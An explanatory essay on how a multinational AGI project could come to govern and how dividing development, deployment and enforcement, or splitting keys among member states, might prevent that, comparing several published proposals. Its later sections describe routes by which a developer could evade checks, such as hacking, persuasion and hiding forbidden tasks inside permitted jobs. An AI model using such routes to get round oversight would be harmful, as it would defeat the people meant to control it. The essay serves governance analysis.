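# Dividing the development, deployment and enforcement of advanced AI so that no global authority can govern alone

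## How a joint AI project could come to govern

A joint AI project would be an organisation in which several governments develop advanced artificial intelligence together. None existed in December 2026. Researchers have drafted plans for one, often as a safer alternative to a project run by the United States alone, but some of them worry that a successful project could turn into a world government. Several designs try to prevent this by dividing power. Some would assign building AI systems, deciding how they are used and enforcing the rules to separate organisations. Others would split a single capability among the member states, for example by giving each a share of a secret key, so that several states must act together before anyone can use it. With no existing project to study, the evidence for and against these designs comes from written proposals, cryptography, small experiments, formal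 models and the history of other international bodies.

### What the project would control

A modern AI system, or model, is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called model weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model. A computer runs the model on an example, scores the output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, then repeats this with a vast number of other examples. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, for weeks or months. The term "compute" refers to these chips and the data centres that house them.

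Answering a request with a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train it. The operator loads the weights onto chips, which then process the request. The chips that trained a model can later run a great many copies of it at once. The weights are a file, which a thief can copy like any other. Anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model for any purpose, so controlling advanced AI largely means controlling weights and compute.

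The plans for a joint project aim to build AGI, which *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do, at lower cost. Forethought, the research organisation behind this plan, studies the transition to advanced AI. It wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, for three reasons. Without rivals close behind, the project could slow down at dangerous moments, and even a pause of a few months might be very valuable. It could also ban some uses of AI and bring others forward. Finally, its model weights would be easier to protect.

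To maintain a monopoly, a joint project would need rules for AI development outside it. Under the Forethought plan, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, members would ban frontier training (the training of the most capable models of the day) outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 arithmetic operations. Above it, a member would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to verify that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the profits and access to some models if they verifiably stayed below the threshold. Otherwise they would lose all AI-related trade. Most proposals are at least this strict. They generally require all frontier development to happen inside the project, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

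### The sudden route

In *AGI and World Government*, a short work-in-progress note published by Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how a joint AI project could end up governing.

The argument starts by assuming that alignment works, meaning that developers can make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they choose. Someone then has to choose those goals. The project would write a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how its AI should behave, but no document covers every case. The most obvious solution is to give the project's governing board the final say on what unclear passages mean and whether to change the text. By default, the board would then have ultimate control over the project's AGI systems and any systems they build.

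Next comes an intelligence explosion, a period in which progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but copies of a capable system could add the equivalent of millions more, and each generation of systems would help to build the next. GovAI thinks this could compress years of progress into months or less. AI systems already do some of this research. As of August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

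A large enough intelligence explosion leads quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Superintelligence gives its owner what MacAskill and Hadshar call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. In their examples, which they admit are speculative, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or sabotage every rival effort to build superintelligence. The project would be a de facto world government even if it never proclaimed itself one, because it alone would decide whether to keep its power or hand it back by publishing the weights or passing them to political leaders.

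An AI project run by a company is the easiest to stop before it can govern, because the company's government has far more force, can watch what it does and can take it over. No government stands above a national project, but other countries could still threaten war, or withhold components that chip-making depends on, until the leading country shared the weights. Those threats are weaker against a coalition of governments, which has more force than any one member, may include the whole semiconductor supply chain, and leaves fewer potential adversaries outside. Bringing more governments into a project to restrain the United States, or any other single country, therefore also makes the project harder for the rest of the world to check.

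MacAskill and Hadshar still favour a coalition, because its members can oppose each other. They illustrate this with a very simple model in which any one democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy, and n countries would have to agree before it could become one. The chance that all of them try is then 0.2^n, or 0.16 per cent for four countries.

The formula assumes that the leaders go wrong independently, which is doubtful. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of a war or panic that makes all four go wrong at once. The total risk is then a little over 5 per cent, about thirty times higher. Also, n counts only the countries whose agreement a takeover would require, which may be far fewer than the countries with a seat on the board. If one member can outvote all the others, or has all the data centres on its soil and no one else can switch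 them off, n is 1 regardless of how many countries are members.

The prospect of a world government could also do harm before one exists. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that it would make excluded countries more likely to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or physically attack the project. They therefore want those countries to receive large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty.

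MacAskill and Hadshar think the likelihood of the sudden route depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the explosion. Speed matters because it widens a lead. If five years of progress fit into six months, a rival three months behind is two and a half years behind at the old pace. Scale is how long the rapid progress lasts, and so how capable the final systems are. If progress soon hits a ceiling, rivals reach the same ceiling. Concentration is the degree to which the project can do all this without outsiders. A project that must keep buying chips from a foreign factory remains open to pressure from whoever controls the factory. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim to know how any of the three will turn out, only that nobody can rule out a fast, large and concentrated explosion.

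The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he contrasts an older picture, in which one program rewrites its own code until it is superintelligent, with today's gradual loop, in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together and AI takes over coding and simple experiments first. Coding may not be the bottleneck, since someone also has to decide which experiments to run and spot the important conceptual problems. GovAI disagrees and thinks, based on preliminary evidence, that the loop could overcome both hard-to-automate tasks and diminishing returns.

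The disagreement is hard to settle with figures like Anthropic's because the possible speed-up depends almost entirely on the last few tasks, and the share of work automated so far is little evidence about those. If people took as long as before over the remaining 74 per cent of the work, automating 26 per cent would speed research up by a factor of at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Automating 95 per cent would raise that limit to 20, and automating all of it would remove this particular limit.

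### The gradual route

If Ord is right, a joint project would last a long time without suddenly becoming dominant, and long-lived organisations tend to change. One such change is mission creep, in which an organisation's tasks and powers grow beyond those its founders gave it. This can happen without an intelligence explosion if the organisation lasts long enough and is useful enough that people keep asking it to do more.

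In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore draw on the sociologist Max Weber and on case studies to trace the expansion of international organisations to the features that make bureaucracies useful. One is impersonal rules, which make a bureaucracy's decisions look like administration, so people submit to them more readily than to an open exercise of power. The other is expertise, because politicians who know less than their officials come to rely on them to shape policy as well as carry it out. Barnett and Finnemore found the common explanation, that officials want bigger budgets and wider remits, too simple, noting that many officials of NATO and of the OSCE, a European security organisation, had opposed the expansion of their own institutions.

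That authority lets an organisation define the problems it exists to solve. For instance, the UN's refugee agency strongly influences who counts as a refugee. Solving one problem also tends to uncover another. Barnett and Finnemore describe how the UN and the European Union began to train police forces in non-Western states. Professional police need courts and prisons, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so a modest training programme grows into a package for remaking a society, even if nobody involved wants power for its own sake.

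A joint AI project would have a great deal of both kinds of authority. Forethought's draft treaty already has the project decide which outside countries are "in good standing", a technical-sounding label that determines whether a country may take part in AI-related trade. The project could also move the training threshold. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so the threshold has to fall to keep covering dangerous models. The project's inspectors would then inspect smaller and smaller data centres without any amendment to its mission.

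The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, expanded its mission in a similar way over half a century. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the bank, describes this in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (2001), an essay in the journal Foreign Affairs. The bank began with loans for railways, roads, ports and power plants. Its staff learned from inflation in Latin America and price controls in South Asia that government policy mattered too, and the bank began using loans to give policy advice. In 1973 its president, Robert McNamara, called for an end to poverty by the close of the century. In the 1980s the bank lent in exchange for promises of economic reform, and by 2001 its work included reconstruction in the Balkans, AIDS in Africa, corruption and biodiversity.

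Most of these steps had a decent reason. According to Einhorn, the bank could keep adding them because it habitually described social goals as inputs to economic growth. It could press Pakistan to educate girls by citing the economic returns, and so enter a political question without appearing to. Each programme then gained supporters who resisted cutting it. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) also blamed the bank's owners, arguing that its goals multiplied partly because member governments and others with influence over it had never agreed on its basic purpose.

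Still, the World Bank did not end up governing the world. Einhorn complains that it had taken on more than any institution could manage. It also had competition, because by then private investors were sending far more money to emerging markets than public lenders were. Babb and Buira (2004) recount in *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* that when many developing countries could borrow from private banks in the 1970s, the bank's sister institution, the International Monetary Fund, was short of borrowers and softened some of its conditions. A joint AI project with a monopoly on frontier models would not face this pressure, because countries that disliked its terms would have no other supplier of comparable AI. The precedent is therefore more worrying for AI than the bank's own record suggests.

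The Fund's history also suggests that mission creep can come from outside an organisation as well as from within. Its 1944 founding agreement made no provision for attaching conditions to loans. Its first arrangement with Peru, in 1954, was two pages long and had no explicit performance targets. The 1993 arrangement was thirteen pages long and covered privatisation and the deregulation of labour law. Babb and Buira attribute the early growth to ordinary bureaucratic routine, but the latest phase mainly to the demands of the US Treasury, the Fund's most powerful constituent. They call this "mission push". In a joint AI project, limits on what the staff may do would not restrain a dominant member that wants the organisation to do more.

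MacAskill and Hadshar suggest making the project's governance explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. This seems a sensible guard against mission creep, in which a project takes on new tasks over decades until it governs everyone, because members would have to reconsider what the organisation has become. It offers much less protection against a project that already has a decisive advantage, because members would need the project's cooperation to enforce the deadline. Designs that divide power from the outset are meant to avoid that dependence.

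## The argument for dividing the three functions

Division by function would give development, deployment and enforcement to different organisations, so that none of them could govern alone. Whether this works depends partly on how the rules define each function, because poor definitions can let one organisation take on part of another's function without breaking the rules.

### Three functions and their boundaries

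Development means gathering data and using it to train, test and improve a model, which produces a set of weights. Deployment means deciding who may use a model and for what, and running it for them. Enforcement means making members and outsiders obey the rules by detecting breaches, judging them and imposing penalties.

A developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research is already deploying it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, which they define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to deploy the most advanced systems internally first. Some may never be released, because a company that uses its best model for AI research can extend its lead by keeping the model to itself.

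Lawmakers have defined deployment differently. The original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act counted a developer's own use of a frontier model as deployment, unless the purpose was to train, develop or evaluate the model or to comply with the law. The amended RAISE Act counts only making a model available to a third party, as does California's *SB 53* (2025). Under separate rules in both states, large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and, by default, send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months.

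The narrow definition of deployment may suit a transparency law, but it would defeat the purpose of a treaty that divides power. Under that definition, a joint project's developer could run a million copies of its best model on any task it liked without this counting as deployment.

A wider definition has a different problem. Developers have to run a model to train and test it, so a treaty cannot simply forbid them to run models. A workable line would have to depend on how the output is used. Using it only to measure the model or adjust its weights is development, while using it for anything else, such as a weapon design, a trading strategy or the code for the next model, is deployment.

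Developers would probably object to the last example, since it would put AI research done by AI under another organisation's control and could slow the whole project. But a treaty that left out this research would exempt the activity that could cause an intelligence explosion. The line would also be hard to police, because chips do much the same arithmetic whatever the output is for. Inspectors would need to examine the computing jobs themselves.

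The line between enforcing rules and governing is also unclear. An inspectorate that only detects breaches and reports them to governments has little power. It has much more if it can also judge and punish, and a body that can switch off everyone's chips is already governing, even if its charter describes it differently.

### Separation, checks and division by member

In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013) distinguishes several principles that people often treat as one. Separation of powers means that each body keeps to its own kind of task. Checks and balances mean that one body can veto another's actions, or must agree to them. The division of power is the more general principle that no person or body should have too much power, whatever parts the power is divided into.

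Division by member splits control of a single capability among the members. Suppose five states each hold a share of the key to a data centre, and starting it takes any three of the shares. All five states have the same kind of power, but none can use it alone. Division by function gives organisations different kinds of power. A project could do both by putting one organisation in charge of development and dividing the key to that organisation's data centre among the members.

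Separation without checks would leave each organisation free within its own domain. The deployment body could refuse to let anyone use a finished model, but it could not stop the developer from training a more dangerous one. Waldron quotes the historian M.J.C. Vile's definition of this "pure doctrine", under which each branch of government performs only its own function and nobody belongs to more than one branch. The branches do not supervise each other, because the existence of several independent bodies is supposed to be enough restraint. Vile concluded in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers* that the doctrine, on its own, had "uniformly failed" to support an effective and stable political system. Working constitutions combined it with other ideas, including checks.

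### Montesquieu and Madison

The French jurist Montesquieu made the classic case for the separation of powers in 1748, in Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws*. He thought that anyone who has power tends to abuse it and push it as far as it will go, so "power should be a check to power". If the same people make the laws and carry them out, they can pass tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically.

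One argument for separation, which Waldron reconstructs from John Locke, is that lawmakers who have to live under their own laws have a reason not to make them oppressive. They lose that reason if they also control how officials apply the laws, because they can then exempt themselves. Similarly, an organisation that both wrote the rules for using AI and chose whom to investigate could write strict rules and not enforce them on its own models.

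Montesquieu also distinguished a power of "resolving", the right to give orders or amend other people's, from a power of "rejecting", the right only to annul them. He wanted the king to be able to reject laws, so that the legislature could not strip him of his office, but thought that liberty would be lost if the king could also make them. In AI, the corresponding distinction is between the power to use a system for one's own ends and the power to stop it from running. A design that divides power is meant to let many parties stop a system without letting any one of them use it alone.

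Montesquieu used Venice as an example of a separation of powers that achieved little. Different bodies made laws, executed them and judged cases, but all their members came from the same nobility, so the three amounted to "almost one and the same power". Three AI organisations would have the same problem if one government chose all their leaders.

Opponents of the proposed United States constitution complained that it mixed the branches of government. James Madison replied in *The Federalist 47* (1788) that they had misread Montesquieu, who objected only when the same people held the whole power of two branches. Madison found that none of the eleven state constitutions he reviewed kept the branches completely separate.

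In *The Federalist 48* (1788), James Madison argued that branches stay separate only if each has some control over the others. Many states had relied on written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", and these had failed. Virginia's constitution declared the three branches separate, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, wrote that all the powers of government had ended up with the legislature. The judges and the executive depended on it for their pay, and some of them for their jobs, so they were unlikely to resist. In Pennsylvania, an official council that met in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury, altered judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed, and often decided cases that belonged to the courts.

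Madison chose these examples to defend a constitution he had helped write, and they concern state legislatures, so they are modest evidence about an international project. But limits on such a project could fail in a similar way. Its developer would probably earn most of the money and make the best tools. If the inspectors were funded from the developer's revenue and used its models to search for violations, they would depend on it much as Virginia's judges depended on the legislature.

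Madison argued in *Federalist 51* (1788) that each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not control their pay. He added that the people in each branch need the "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others, meaning the power to refuse and a reason to use it.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to a joint AI project, the case for division by function has four premises:

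1. An organisation can govern through AI only if it controls development, deployment and enforcement.
2. An organisation that lacks one of these functions can neither build it nor seize it.
3. The other organisations are willing to refuse their cooperation.
4. They notice what is happening early enough for a refusal to work.

If all four premises are true, no organisation can govern alone. The conclusion does not cover organisations that collude, and it is no more certain than the least certain premise.

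### Whether one function is enough to govern

The argument for dividing the three functions is that governing seems to require all of them. An organisation that only trains models is not allowed to use them. One that only deploys models depends on another organisation for the next model, and one that only enforces rules has no AI to use.

Suppose that every advanced AI chip needs a new digital licence each month to keep running, and that a single organisation issues the licences. The organisation has never trained a model and has no say in what people use AI for, but hospitals, power grids and most businesses in many countries depend on AI. If the organisation tells one country to change its tax laws or lose its licences, and the country gives in, the organisation has governed through enforcement alone.

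Engineers have proposed chips with a licensing mechanism of this kind. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine the flexHEG, a proposed tamper-proof addition to AI chips that would check or enforce agreed rules. They consider letting rival blocs of countries design the protective casing around each other's chips. They think the same arrangement would probably not work for the processor that enforces the rules, because a bloc could plant flaws in the licensing mechanism and later use them to restrict the other bloc's chips.

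Even if the licensing organisation can only stop AI systems and cannot make them work on its behalf, it can give orders by threatening to stop them, as long as it may choose whom to stop and for what reason. The more the target needs AI, the stronger the threat. A country where AI does a twentieth of the work could manage without it for a while, but a country where AI does nearly all of the work could not. The organisation would therefore become more powerful as AI spread, without any change to its charter.

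Control of deployment has a similar weakness. If only one organisation decides who may use frontier models, it can reward its allies with access and punish others by refusing it. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it refused access for safety reasons or as a punishment.

The premise that an organisation must control all three functions therefore holds only if the organisation lacks broad discretion to cut others off. Designers can try to remove that discretion, and Waldron's own defence of the separation of powers suggests how. He values it mainly because it makes a government act in steps. A legislature must make a general rule, and a court must find that a particular person broke it, before officials may act against that person. An enforcement body that could switch off chips only after one organisation had made a rule and another had found a breach would have much less power to threaten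 others. The members could also divide the licence keys among themselves, so that no single office could withhold a licence alone.

These steps take time. Locke also thought it almost impracticable to put a community's force under separate commands, because this would sooner or later cause "disorder and ruin". This worry is serious if an illegal training run continues while two organisations argue over whether to stop it.

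### Whether a developer could build what it lacks

The premise that an organisation cannot build or seize a function it lacks is harder to defend. In Madison's time, a branch of government that wanted to take over needed soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom might refuse. A developer with sufficiently capable AI would need far fewer people, because it already has the weights and chips to run copies of its model, which could do the work instead.

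Such a developer lacks the deployment function only formally, because it can deploy its model by giving it a task. It could then try to build the means of enforcement. Raising an army or automating the economy, as in the Forethought note, would take factories, materials and time, and the other organisations might notice. Persuasion and hacking would need none of these, so they seem more worrying. Stix and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion inside a developer could let it accumulate power undetected, which could disrupt democratic institutions. Nobody has yet observed AI systems in such a role, but if this reasoning is right, a developer could acquire the other two functions without being granted them.

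Giving the weights to the deployment body would only move the problem there. With a full copy and enough chips, that body could use the model to do AI research and become a developer itself.

A government might also try to seize a joint project's data centres on its soil. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how the United States government might do something similar by bringing all AGI development into one project under its direct control. One possible route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Using these powers could amount to a ban on frontier training outside that project. The joint project's treaty could forbid seizure, but the prohibition would be another parchment barrier unless other members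 could make the data centres useless to whoever seized them.

In each of these cases, whoever holds both the weights and the compute can take over the other functions. Division by function alone always leaves some organisation in that position. The main reason for adding division by member is to prevent the developer from running its own model alone. The members might split the weights so that no one has a complete copy, or build data centres that can run only with keys from several states. The developer's staff could then design a training run but could not start it until enough members agreed.

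Madison had a comparable problem, because he thought the legislature was bound to be the strongest branch of a republic and that no design could give every branch an equal power of self-defence. His solution was to divide the legislature into two houses, chosen in different ways and connected as little as possible. He also saw a "double security" in the American federal system, which divided power between the national government and the states and then among the branches of each. The two houses are the closer parallel to division by member, because neither could pass a law without the other, just as one key holder could not start the data centre. A state government could do many things by itself.

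Division by member also has limits. Developers must run models to train them, so the members would have to approve a great many jobs. The members might begin to approve these routinely, and the developer could hide a forbidden task inside a permitted one. The protection also ends if a complete copy of the weights reaches chips that the members do not control.

### Willingness and timing

The premise that other organisations will refuse depends on their motives. A deployment body may have the legal right to reject a model and still approve it, because its officials want the benefits, fear a rival or expect the developer to reward them. The premise holds only if enough of the people with the power to refuse expect to lose more by going along than by resisting, or care enough about the rules to accept what they lose by resisting. This must remain true in an emergency, when the developer can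 argue that any delay is dangerous.

The premise about noticing in time holds only if, after an organisation makes its first move towards taking control, the others notice, agree on a refusal and carry it out before that organisation becomes impossible to stop.

Suppose that the developer reports on its internal use of AI every three months and that the other organisations need six months to act. If the developer reports honestly at the end of the period in which it makes its first move, D + R is at most nine months. That is fast enough if a takeover would need two years, but too slow if an intelligence explosion cuts the time needed to four months, however determined the other organisations are.

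Designers can try to shorten both delays. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which applies constitutional ideas to AI, proposes independent oversight bodies with subpoena power, which could demand information without waiting for a report. Designers could reduce R by making a data centre shut down automatically unless enough members keep renewing their approval. Members could then refuse by doing nothing instead of organising a response, and R would be no longer than the time left on the current approval.

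## Proposals for separate organisations

Researchers have published several plans to divide the building and control of advanced AI among different bodies. Most separate the bodies to keep related tasks together or to copy existing institutions. Few do so to stop any one body from governing alone. The plan that focuses most on concentrated power, MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", puts development, deployment and enforcement under a single board and relies on dividing power among its members. All the plans exist only on paper, so they show what their designers wanted but are a poor guide to how the bodies would behave.

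### Bodies sorted by task

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight tasks that might need international organisations, including safety research, building frontier AI, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorted these tasks into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced models and spread access to them, and an AI Safety Project would research how to make them safe.

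They chose this grouping because the tasks within each institution have "internal synergies" and because existing organisations already combine similar tasks. They did not claim that it was the best grouping, and they were open to merging the institutions. They thought the Commission and the Safety Project, for example, would make "an obvious pairing", which suggests that they had not separated the two to limit their power. The only barrier they wanted was between the Commission's experts and politicians, to keep national interests out of the science.

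The Governance Organization would also depend heavily on the Collaborative, much as Virginia's judges relied on the legislature for their pay. The Governance Organization would have no penalties of its own, so Ho and colleagues suggest that countries might follow its standards in return for access to the models the Collaborative develops. They add that the Collaborative's technology might help to monitor compliance.

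*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes further towards separate organisations, borrowing mostly from the control of nuclear technology. National regulators would approve large training runs and the release of models. An International AI Agency would set standards and inspect data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear plants. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced chips would sell them only to countries that met the agency's standards. A partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies would train the frontier models, and the agency could oversee the partnership.

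This comes close to division by function, because the developer does not inspect itself and the inspectors do not impose the punishment. But Belfield's stated reason for the arrangement is that the agency and the chip agreement can "reinforce one another". Exporters could cite the agency's findings when refusing to sell chips, and the threat of refusal would give countries a reason to admit inspectors. Belfield thinks the threat would work because countries gain little by stockpiling chips that newer generations soon make uncompetitive, and because many of the steps in making chips can each be done by only one to three companies.

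The separation would do less to restrain the United States. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China. The chip agreement would need the active participation of only the United States and a few allies, and the partnership would probably have much the same members. Within the partnership, the US government would make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could complain or leave. American security agencies would guard the data centres, which would be on American soil. Montesquieu's objection to Venice applies, since largely the same governments would control the developer, the inspectors and the supply of chips.

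Those governments would also have a conflict of interest over chips. Belfield suggests that manufacturers could eventually sell the newest chips first, or even exclusively, to the partnership. The countries that withheld chips from rule-breakers would then benefit from having fewer competitors. Belfield accepts that replacing about four frontier developers with one "would be an additional concentration" of power, and asks for strong scrutiny of the partnership, such as congressional and judicial oversight, which would both come from American institutions.

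Two other plans from 2024 keep a laboratory separate from its overseers. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention with a council, a commission, an agency, a laboratory and an adjudicator. *A Narrow Path* combines an international laboratory called GUARD with separate oversight bodies. An adjudicator is a useful addition because it allows someone other than the accuser to make a finding before any use of force, as Waldron wanted. Its independence would still depend on who appoints its members, pays them and supplies their evidence.

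### One developer, or none

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that MAGIC be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and that it do so in one highly secure facility. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a limit. The paper suggests 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, could continue outside MAGIC.

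They favour a monopoly because they think testing a finished model comes too late, since it might gain dangerous abilities during training. Someone must therefore watch the training and be able to stop it, which they think requires "centralized, tightly controlled, and constant oversight" and hence a single developer. It is doubtful that such oversight requires a single developer, because inspectors with the power to stop a training run could also work in the data centres of several competing developers.

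In this version of MAGIC, the consortium would have a monopoly on advanced AI development, but its member governments would enforce it. They would do so by ordering cloud-computing companies to refuse large training runs, verifying each other's compliance and restricting chip exports to countries that broke the rules.

Members might still find it hard to know what the consortium was doing. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could join the moratorium while few took part in the most advanced research. They also want MAGIC's research vetted before other scientists see it, including those from member countries. These precautions would help keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but would also make it harder for members to notice an attempt to take control in time to refuse their cooperation.

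*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) gives MAGIC several more functions. MAGIC would enforce the limit on training and decide when to change it. Companies training models below that limit but above a second, lower one would have to prove their systems safe to national regulators certified by MAGIC. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency and quickly getting developers or cloud providers to stop training a model or withdraw it from use. Governments would rehearse using it, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

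Miotti and Wasil expect MAGIC to bring advanced AI under democratic oversight, but they describe no board, voting rule or court that could overrule it. This is especially a problem because MAGIC would control the training limit, which would bind every competitor but not MAGIC itself. Each time MAGIC lowered the limit, its monopoly would grow. Locke warned of the same danger when lawmakers can exempt themselves from the laws they make.

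MAGIC would have good reasons to lower the limit often. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 within three years to cover models of the same capability. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a reduction was for safety or for MAGIC's own advantage.

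Scher and colleagues avoid this conflict of interest by leaving out a joint developer. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. With a few exceptions, their draft agreement would prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 operations. It would require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research into more powerful or efficient training methods. It mentions a jointly monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the ban, perhaps decades later.

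An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect data centres, monitor training and oversee the research restrictions. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

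The thresholds fit together reasonably well. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. Running continuously at full speed, they would take two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach 10^22. Someone with this many unmonitored chips would find a prohibited run very slow, but could fairly easily carry out a smaller one that required approval.

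Scher and colleagues say their arrangement "centralizes only those few functions which must be centralized". They wanted the technical body to decide quickly while governments gave up as little autonomy as possible. The arrangement is therefore partly meant to limit the international body's power, though mainly for the sake of its members. For example, its Director-General could tighten the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore restore the looser limits by refusing to approve the change.

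The Council would also appoint the Director-General, have the power to recall them, and set the technical body's budget, which Council members would fund. This is the opposite of Madison's advice on appointments and pay. The technical body would find it very hard to take over, but equally hard to resist the United States and China if both wanted to bend the rules.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan for Forethought sets out in much more detail how a joint developer would be run. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong and offers them to give people something concrete to criticise.

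The plan has nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included for their part in making chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. Taiwan and China could both become non-founding members, as could other countries, the European Union and companies worth more than $1 trillion. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to achieve meaningful international control.

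MacAskill imagines a small group of democracies first agreeing terms among themselves, which would give them more leverage in negotiations with the United States. They could offer to share costs and supply chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, or to ban their citizens from working on American projects. After reaching a deal, they would invite other countries to join.

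Members would buy shares in the organisation, and countries would vote in proportion to their holdings, with the United States holding just over half. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Every country that contributed more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a representative on the board of governors.

The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise carry out, and it would own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could supply alone. A larger majority would be necessary for major decisions, which include:

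- which company to hire
- what limits to place on the AI's constitution, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to let private companies own and sell the technology
- whether to reject a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing, and so may take part in AI-related trade
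- how to amend the treaty
- how to enforce the organisation's agreements.

This list gives the same board the final say over development, deployment and enforcement. The plan has no separate inspectorate or court. The hired company would do the technical work, but the board would choose it and own what it made, so the company would have little formal power to refuse the board.

One of the main aims of MacAskill's plan is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, because that could lead to a world dictatorship. MacAskill describes the plan's rules for major decisions as "meaningful constraints on US power". The plan would also split the encrypted model weights among the founding members and give each of them access to kill switches for the data centres. These measures divide power among the members and might stop the United States from taking over the project, but no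 outside organisation could stop the board if enough of its members agreed.

The list of major decisions is also ambiguous, because the draft treaty does not define deployment. If the word covers only release to outsiders, as in the New York and California laws, the United States alone could decide to use a new model for AI research inside the project. The members could prevent this by listing internal use as a major decision, but they would then have to vote on it often.

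The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived. The draft does not specify who would appoint this committee. If the board did, and wanted to keep its powers, it would have a reason to choose experts who were reluctant to conclude that AGI had arrived.

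### The functions compared

The table shows who would perform each function. "None named" means that the plan assigns the function to no particular body.

| Proposal | Develops | Decides on deployment | Inspects | Punishes | Settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, four institutions | Frontier AI Collaborative | Collaborative, for its own models | Possibly the Governance Organization | Individual states, through import limits | None named |
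| Hausenloy and colleagues, MAGIC | MAGIC | None named; member states may deploy | Member states check each other | Member states, through export controls | None named |
| Miotti and Wasil, MAGIC | MAGIC; companies below its limit | National regulators, for companies' models; MAGIC's kill switch can withdraw models | MAGIC and national regulators | MAGIC and member states | None named |
| Belfield, four institutions | US-led partnership | National regulators | International AI Agency | Chip-exporting states | None named |
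| Scher and colleagues, MIRI agreement | Nobody above the limit | Owners of existing models, on monitored chips | Technical body, the United States and China | Executive Council and individual states | Executive Council |
| Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" | Hired companies | Board | No separate inspectorate | Board | None named |

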